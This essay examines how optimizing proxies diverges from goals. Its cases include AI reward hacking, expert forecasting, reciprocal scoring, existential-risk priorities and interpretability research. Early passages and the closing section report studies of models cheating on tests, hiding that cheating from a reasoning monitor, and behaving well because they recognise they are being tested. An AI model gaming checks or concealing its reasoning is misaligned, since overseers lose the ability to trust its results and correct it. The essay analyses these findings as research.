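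In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained models on a flawed reward. Each question came with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, and the researchers rewarded the model for choosing it. The models learned to choose it more than 99 per cent of the time, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hint in their written reasoning less than 2 per cent of the time. A model's written reasoning may therefore give no sign that it is cheating. The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training leads to cheating, because the researchers rewarded nothing else.

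*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures cheating in models that were not trained to cheat for the experiment. It changes the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by breaking the instructions, for example by rewriting a test or adding a special case for the tested input. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of one set of tasks adapted from SWE-bench, where an honest model would have passed none. The tasks were unusual, so this isn't an estimate of how often GPT-5 cheats in normal use.

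### When cheating affects the measurement

Cheating also makes a model's capability hard to measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated. METR didn't consider these figures robust.

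The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model and the tasks are the same. Counting a cheated attempt as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting it as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the work honestly, and nobody knows whether that's true. Leaving out cheated attempts is reasonable only if the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on the others, but it may have cheated mainly on the hardest ones. A developer deciding whether to trust a model with a week's work needs to know how often it cheats as well as how long its horizon is.

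### Limiting the optimization

The simplest remedy is to optimize less. In the power-law example, picking at random among all options that score at least 4 gives an expected goal value of 1.78, while searching an enormous number of options for the highest score gives little more than 1. Kwa and colleagues note that an upper limit on the reward rules out the failure they describe, because a few extreme answers can't then produce a huge average reward.

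A limit also prevents gains when the proxy is good. With normal errors, a person who stops at 4 misses the better options that score 6. Neth suggests stopping when the true value starts to fall, then looking for a better proxy. This requires less knowledge than measuring the goal exactly, but people still have to notice the fall, work out whether the optimization caused it, and be able to stop. If the harm takes five years to appear, they may go far past the best point before they notice.

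### Using several proxies

Averaging several proxies reduces the errors they don't share, as it did with the measures of anxiety. In the first example, an option that scores 4 on one proxy has an expected goal value of 2. If it averages 4 on four such proxies, the expected value is 3.2. If half of each proxy's error variance comes from an error that all four share, the expected value is only about 2.5, and adding more such proxies could not raise it above 2.7.

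When errors are heavy-tailed, the median is safer than the average, because an error of 30 in one of three proxies raises the average by 10 but may leave the median unchanged. Neither method helps with an attribute that every proxy omits. An optimizer that maximizes happiness, health and income together will sacrifice beauty if all four draw on the same resources.

### Keeping a measure out of the reward

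A developer can also keep a second proxy out of the reward and use it only for checking. If an option scores 4 on the first proxy, and the second proxy's error is independent, the option's score on the second will average 2. The gap shows how much of the original score was luck. But if the developer trains a thousand versions and keeps the one that scores highest on the second proxy, that score will also be too high.

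Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) found a more serious version of this problem in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They used one language model to monitor the written reasoning of another, which often wrote that it was going to cheat on a programming task. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, the model learned to keep cheating without writing that it would, which made the monitor less useful.

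Manheim discusses similar methods for people, including secret metrics, random choice among metrics, and metrics chosen after the work is finished. If a school waits until June to announce which subjects it will examine, teachers have less reason to neglect any subject in March. But people can't easily learn from a metric they don't know about, and they may think it unfair if their pay depends on it. Using a secret metric only to audit the system mostly avoids the objection about fairness. For example, an education ministry could set an unannounced test for a random sample of pupils, attach no reward to the results, and compare them with the scores that determine teachers' pay.

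## Whether a proxy can be justified for outcomes too distant to check

A ministry can use an unannounced test to check whether exam scores have stopped reflecting what pupils know. A foundation that wants people to be well fed in 2150 can't check its proxy this way, because nobody can observe the outcome yet and no record shows which of today's measures predict conditions that far ahead. Psychologists can't observe constructs such as anxiety either, but they can compare several indicators of it today, whereas most indicators of nutrition in 2150 don't exist yet.

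### Chains of proxies

The foundation could try to predict the distant outcome in stages. Suppose it pays for crop research. Countries that spend more on research have better seeds ten years later, and better seeds predict larger harvests. Larger harvests predict higher farm incomes, which predict more schooling, which predicts better nutrition in later generations. No single study covers all six stages, but separate studies might cover the five links between them.

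Measure each stage in standard deviations from its average, and suppose that each equals 0.8 times the stage before it plus an independent error. A country whose research spending is 1 standard deviation above average should then have seeds 0.8 above average, harvests 0.64 above average, and so on. The correlations multiply, so the correlation between the first stage and the last is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33.

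If the stages are normally distributed, a single link with a correlation of 0.8 correctly predicts whether a country will be above or below average about 80 per cent of the time, but the whole chain does so only 61 per cent of the time. To match that single link, each of the five links would need a correlation of 0.956. Errors in the estimated correlations also compound. If every correlation is really 0.7 rather than 0.8, the chain's correlation is 0.17, about half what the foundation expected.

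This calculation assumes that every relationship is linear, that each stage affects later ones only through the next stage (the surrogacy assumption repeated at every step), and that the links stay the same over time. The foundation has evidence about schooling and nutrition from the twentieth century, but needs the link to hold in the twenty-second.

One direct effect that the foundation has left out can reverse the result. Suppose the new seeds need so much irrigation that the groundwater eventually runs out, and each extra standard deviation of research spending lowers nutrition in 2150 by 0.5 for this reason. The last link could still show a correlation of 0.8 if schooling did more good than it appeared to, with an effect of about 1.0. Since research and schooling have a correlation of 0.41, the correlation between research and nutrition in 2150 would be

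(1.0 × 0.41) − 0.5 = −0.09.

All five links look as strong as before, but spending more on research leaves people slightly worse fed.

The foundation could detect this by skipping a stage. If the chain were complete, farm incomes would correlate with nutrition in 2150 at 0.64, but the loss of groundwater reduces this to 0.55. But the check needs data on the last stage, so the foundation could only run it on an earlier period, for example by comparing incomes in 1900 with nutrition in 1980. That wouldn't reveal a side effect of seeds that farmers hadn't yet planted.

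### Forecasts over 25 years

An expert might know about the groundwater even if no dataset includes it, so the foundation could ask experts to predict the distant outcome directly. There is little evidence about how well this works. Some old forecasts are easy to check. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes a 1980 prediction that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion by 2000, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. But Open Philanthropy notes that many other forecasts are too vague to score, or concern quantities that nobody measures reliably any more.

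Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts they had collected in 1988 and 1997. Both groups of forecasters had estimated how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group had also estimated the chances that particular borders would change or regions would secede. Each forecast's score was the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent gives a score of 0.25.

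Experts on nuclear proliferation had an average error score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for the other forecasters. When the experts thought a country was more likely than not to go nuclear, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, while the others were wrong 45 per cent of the time. Expertise didn't help with borders, where the experts averaged 0.097 and the others 0.092, though both groups beat a formula that was given the overall rate of border changes in advance. With each extra year, errors also grew about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. How far ahead people can forecast therefore depends on the subject, and success with one subject is weak evidence about another.

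The study had only 13 participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only three countries on the lists became declared nuclear powers. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly, and say they gave forecasters easy questions in a placid period of history. Even 25 years isn't long for someone who cares about outcomes in 2150, and *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, a commentary on the study, calls these forecasts "medium-term".

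In 1997 the forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The proliferation experts gave lower figures than the others for the next 10 years (5 per cent, compared with 13) and 25 years (11, compared with 18), but nearly the same figure for 100 years (40, compared with 42). So even if the experts' better record makes them more trustworthy, relying on their forecasts instead of the others' hardly changes the estimate for 2097.

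The experts' better record on nuclear war is also weak evidence. On average, the experts gave an 89 per cent chance that there would be no nuclear war by 2022, and the others gave 82 per cent, so the absence of a war favours the experts by a ratio of only 1.09 to 1. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if a war had broken out before 2007, the experts would have scored worse on their 10- and 25-year forecasts, at 0.85 compared with 0.73. Forecasters of rare disasters can have a good record simply because none happened in the period they were forecasting.

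### When agreement can stand in for accuracy

A long wait also removes the reward for being right, because forecasters can't collect a prize if they die before the outcome is known. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a prize that organisers can pay without waiting for the outcome. They divide skilled forecasters into two separate teams and reward each person for predicting the other team's median answer.

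The idea is that if everyone expects the other team to look hard for the truth, the best way to predict its answer is to do the same. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the most accurate answer a Schelling point, meaning an answer that people can converge on without communicating. But other answers can be Schelling points too. Karger and colleagues imagine three people predicting how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century. They could all win by saying zero, or by copying a figure from a quick search, as long as they all did the same. If they know that at least one of them will always do the research, and expect anyone who does it to reach the same answer, all three can match only if the others do the research too.

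In a simple version of their model, a forecaster wants both to be accurate and to match the others, so she reports a weighted average of her own estimate and the one she expects from them. Suppose she thinks pandemics will kill 100 million people but expects the other team to say 60 million. If she gives the two aims equal weight, she'll report 80 million. Karger and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that everyone's information is right on average, so she has no reason to expect the others to be wrong in a particular direction. They think choosing forecasters with strong records makes this assumption more realistic.

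They also warn that forecasters might put in little effort, secretly coordinate, or ignore evidence that they think the other team will miss. Large teams that share information help with the last of these. If each of 50 people has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent.

In a test of the method, 1,284 people predicted things such as the weather and oil prices less than four weeks ahead. One group competed to be closest to the actual outcomes, another competed to be closest to the predictions of expert forecasters, and a third had no reward for accuracy. On the main measure, the first two groups did about equally well and both beat the third. On a second measure, which also counted the ranges people gave, the group that predicted the experts did slightly worse than the group that predicted outcomes.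 The test favoured the method because the experts were competing for a prize for predicting the actual outcomes, whereas on a question about 2150 both teams would only be predicting each other.

A second study was closer to that situation. In summer 2020, two teams of about a dozen forecasters estimated how many American lives each of 13 COVID-19 policies would save. The two teams' rankings of the policies correlated at 0.83. They also predicted total deaths without any new policy. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, but the United States reported almost 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The ranking could still be right, and later research supported parts of it, such as the low positions of contact tracing and bans on gatherings of more than 50 people. But the forecasters ranked a three-week stay-at-home order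 as the best single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders.

Two teams of forecasters can agree because they make the same mistakes, just as several anxiety questionnaires can agree because they share the same flaws. The teams' agreement is good evidence of accuracy when they have done well on similar questions and use different information. Nobody has such a record for events a century away.

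Skilled groups don't always agree, either. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists were more pessimistic about threats to humanity than generalists with excellent forecasting records, especially about the long-run threat from AI. Four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views. An organiser who used reciprocal scoring within each group could get two confident, conflicting answers and have no way to choose between them.

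Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that the method would be worth using even if it improved decisions only over the next one to five years, because even a small reduction in the risk of a global catastrophe would save many lives in expectation.

### Survival as a stand-in for a good future

People could pursue a simpler aim that would probably make the distant future better, instead of predicting it in detail. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that people who want to do as much good as possible should usually maximize the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. He defines this as the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential. He offers this aim as a rule of thumb, since there are other moral aims.

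The later effects of extinction are certain, unlike those of the crop research. If humanity dies out in 2090, it will still be extinct in 2500, so someone who wants to prevent extinction mainly has to predict what will happen this century. Bostrom had also argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that safety matters far more than speed. If civilisation could last a billion years, delaying its growth by 10 million years would lose it about 1 per cent of its future. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would roughly make up for that loss.

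However, surviving this century doesn't guarantee surviving the next. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20 per cent in every century. Humanity would then survive 4 more centuries on average. Halving the risk in this century alone would raise that average to 0.9 × (1 + 4) = 4.5, and removing this century's risk completely would raise it only to 5. The philosopher David Thorstad has used this kind of calculation to argue that reducing the risk of extinction can be less valuable than people assume when that risk is high. Bostrom's defenders therefore have to rely on a prediction about the distant future, namely that the danger will fall sharply at some point, for instance because people have settled on other planets or learned to control dangerous technology.

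William MacAskill's essay series *Better Futures* (2025) raises a different objection, that survival is too narrow an aim. The value of the future depends on whether humanity survives and how good things are if it does. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and its future if it survives is on average a tenth as good as the best one possible. The expected value is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Removing all risk of extinction would raise it to 0.10, while making the future a fifth as good as the best, with the same risk, would raise it to 0.16. MacAskill thinks figures like the one-tenth are plausible because a society could go right in most ways and still lose most of the possible value through a single moral mistake.

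Bostrom's defenders can reply that a future with a tenth of the possible value would already count as an existential catastrophe, if the loss were permanent. But this makes avoiding existential catastrophe much less useful as a proxy, because it is easy to tell whether humanity is extinct but very hard to tell whether it has permanently lost most of its potential. A cut-off also ignores improvements that don't cross it. If a future has to be half as good as the best to be acceptable, raising its value from 10% to 40% of the best doesn't count as an improvement.

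A stronger reply is that extinction is permanent, while most improvements to society don't last. If a good law has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each century, it has only a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten centuries. MacAskill answers that some of this century's decisions, such as the rules for settling space or a constitution that AI systems enforce after its founders have died, could last far longer than past ones. His answer depends on predictions at least as uncertain as the forecasts about borders. It is still easier to be confident about extinction, but MacAskill's calculation shows that the easiest aim to pursue could leave out most of the goal.

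### Not knowing which act is better

In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves raises the deeper worry that people may have no idea which of two acts will have better effects in the long run. Sometimes this doesn't matter. For example, helping someone across the road might delay a driver and change which children are born, with enormous effects centuries later. But there is no more reason to expect those effects to be good than bad, so people can ignore them.

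Greaves thinks other cases are harder because there are real arguments on both sides and no obvious way to weigh them. Saving children from malaria might make a country richer and more stable, or it might change the size of its population in ways that do more harm than good. Suppose that the immediate benefit is 1, and that the long-run effect is +100 with probability *p* and −100 otherwise. The expected value is

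1 + 100(2*p* − 1),

which is positive only if *p* is more than 0.495. If the evidence can't narrow *p* any further than between 0.4 and 0.6, the expected value could be anywhere from −19 to +21. The immediate benefit is certain, but it hardly affects the answer.

One reply is to settle on a best guess for *p*. At exactly 0.5, the long-run effects cancel out and the programme is worth 1. But someone who guessed 0.49 would reject it, and nobody has evidence precise enough to choose between those guesses. Another reply is to ignore the unpredictable effects and judge the programme by the lives it saves now. This is reasonable for someone who values those lives for their own sake, but it no longer treats the immediate benefit as a proxy.

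People who favour Bostrom's aim can say that preventing extinction is a better bet than malaria nets for someone who cares about the distant future, because its long-run effect is less ambiguous. It probably is, but they still need to know that a particular project reduces the risk and that the future it protects will contain more good than bad. People can disagree about the chance that the future will be good overall even when they agree about every forecast for this century.

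### Interpretability research on AI models

AI researchers face this problem on a shorter timescale. Many want to make sure that very capable future AI systems are safe, but they can only study the ones that exist now. One approach is interpretability research, which tries to explain why a model behaves as it does, often by examining its internal workings.

Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim argue in *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) that people want interpretability when they can't fully specify their goals. A post office doesn't need explanations from a machine that sorts letters by postcode, because it can count the machine's mistakes. A hospital can't list every way a diagnostic system might be unsafe or unfair, so doctors want to see the system's reasons and judge for themselves. On this account, interpretability is a proxy for safety, fairness and other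 aims that nobody has managed to turn into a test.

Researchers then need a way to measure interpretability. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish tests in which people use explanations for a real task, tests in which people do a simpler task, and formal measures that involve no people, such as the size of a decision tree. Formal measures are the cheapest, but a tree's size is only a proxy for how understandable it is, which is in turn a proxy for how safe it is. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend formal measures mainly for kinds of model that people have already found understandable.

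In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a case in which researchers had relied on a misleading formal measure. The interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many components, in the hope that each will match a recognizable concept. The team judged its progress partly by how accurately the components reproduced the original activity. Accuracy improved, but nobody knew how much was enough or what an improvement meant for safety. The team learned more from tests on practical tasks. It had predicted, for example, that detectors built from these components would work better on unfamiliar data, and this was mostly false. The team moved most of its effort elsewhere, though it still thinks the method is good for discovering unexpected things about a model.

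It now recommends that researchers choose a goal that would help advanced AI go well, then a "proxy task" on today's models that shows whether they are getting closer to that goal. It considers a proxy task good if success would make the researchers believe they had made progress towards the goal.

The team's main example comes from Anthropic. When the company tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for bad behaviour, the rate had unexpectedly fallen to zero. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and was behaving well in order to pass them. When researchers subtracted a pattern in its internal activity that corresponded to this recognition, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. The goal is to do the same for much more capable models, and Sonnet 4.5 was one of the best stand-ins available. Google DeepMind acknowledges that subtracting the pattern may have caused the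 bad behaviour instead of revealing it, but considers this unlikely.

*Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the change of direction but warns that a proxy task is likely to drift from its goal as researchers optimize for the task. The team gives the same warning, with the example of a lie detector that picks up only open admissions, such as "I should lie now", and so could get a perfect score while missing every strategic lie. The team recommends that researchers keep looking for ways the task could diverge from the goal, and change the task when it does. This is sensible, but it relies on people anticipating the failure.

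Other critics think the approach will crowd out understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers can't pursue understanding and practical results side by side, because the measurable goal takes over. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that important discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be used for. Another commenter replies that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements.

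The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. It suggests checking after about two weeks whether an exploration has produced anything useful. It also says that a proxy task can measure understanding. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. The test was imperfect because the investigators had some of the documents used to train the goal into the model, and could find it by searching them.

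The most serious objection is that future AI may work too differently for today's tasks to be informative, just as data from the twentieth century may not apply to schooling in the twenty-second century. The team replies that if dangerous systems arrive soon, they will probably resemble current ones. That assumption is reasonable over a few years but much weaker over several decades.

Interpretability researchers have one advantage over the foundation planning for 2150 because new models appear every few months. They can take methods that worked on last year's models and test them on this year's, including models with a different design. If success on the proxy tasks kept predicting success on the next generation, they would have evidence for one of the steps connecting the proxy to the distant outcome. They would still have to guess whether the proxy works for a model that can hide its intentions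 from them.
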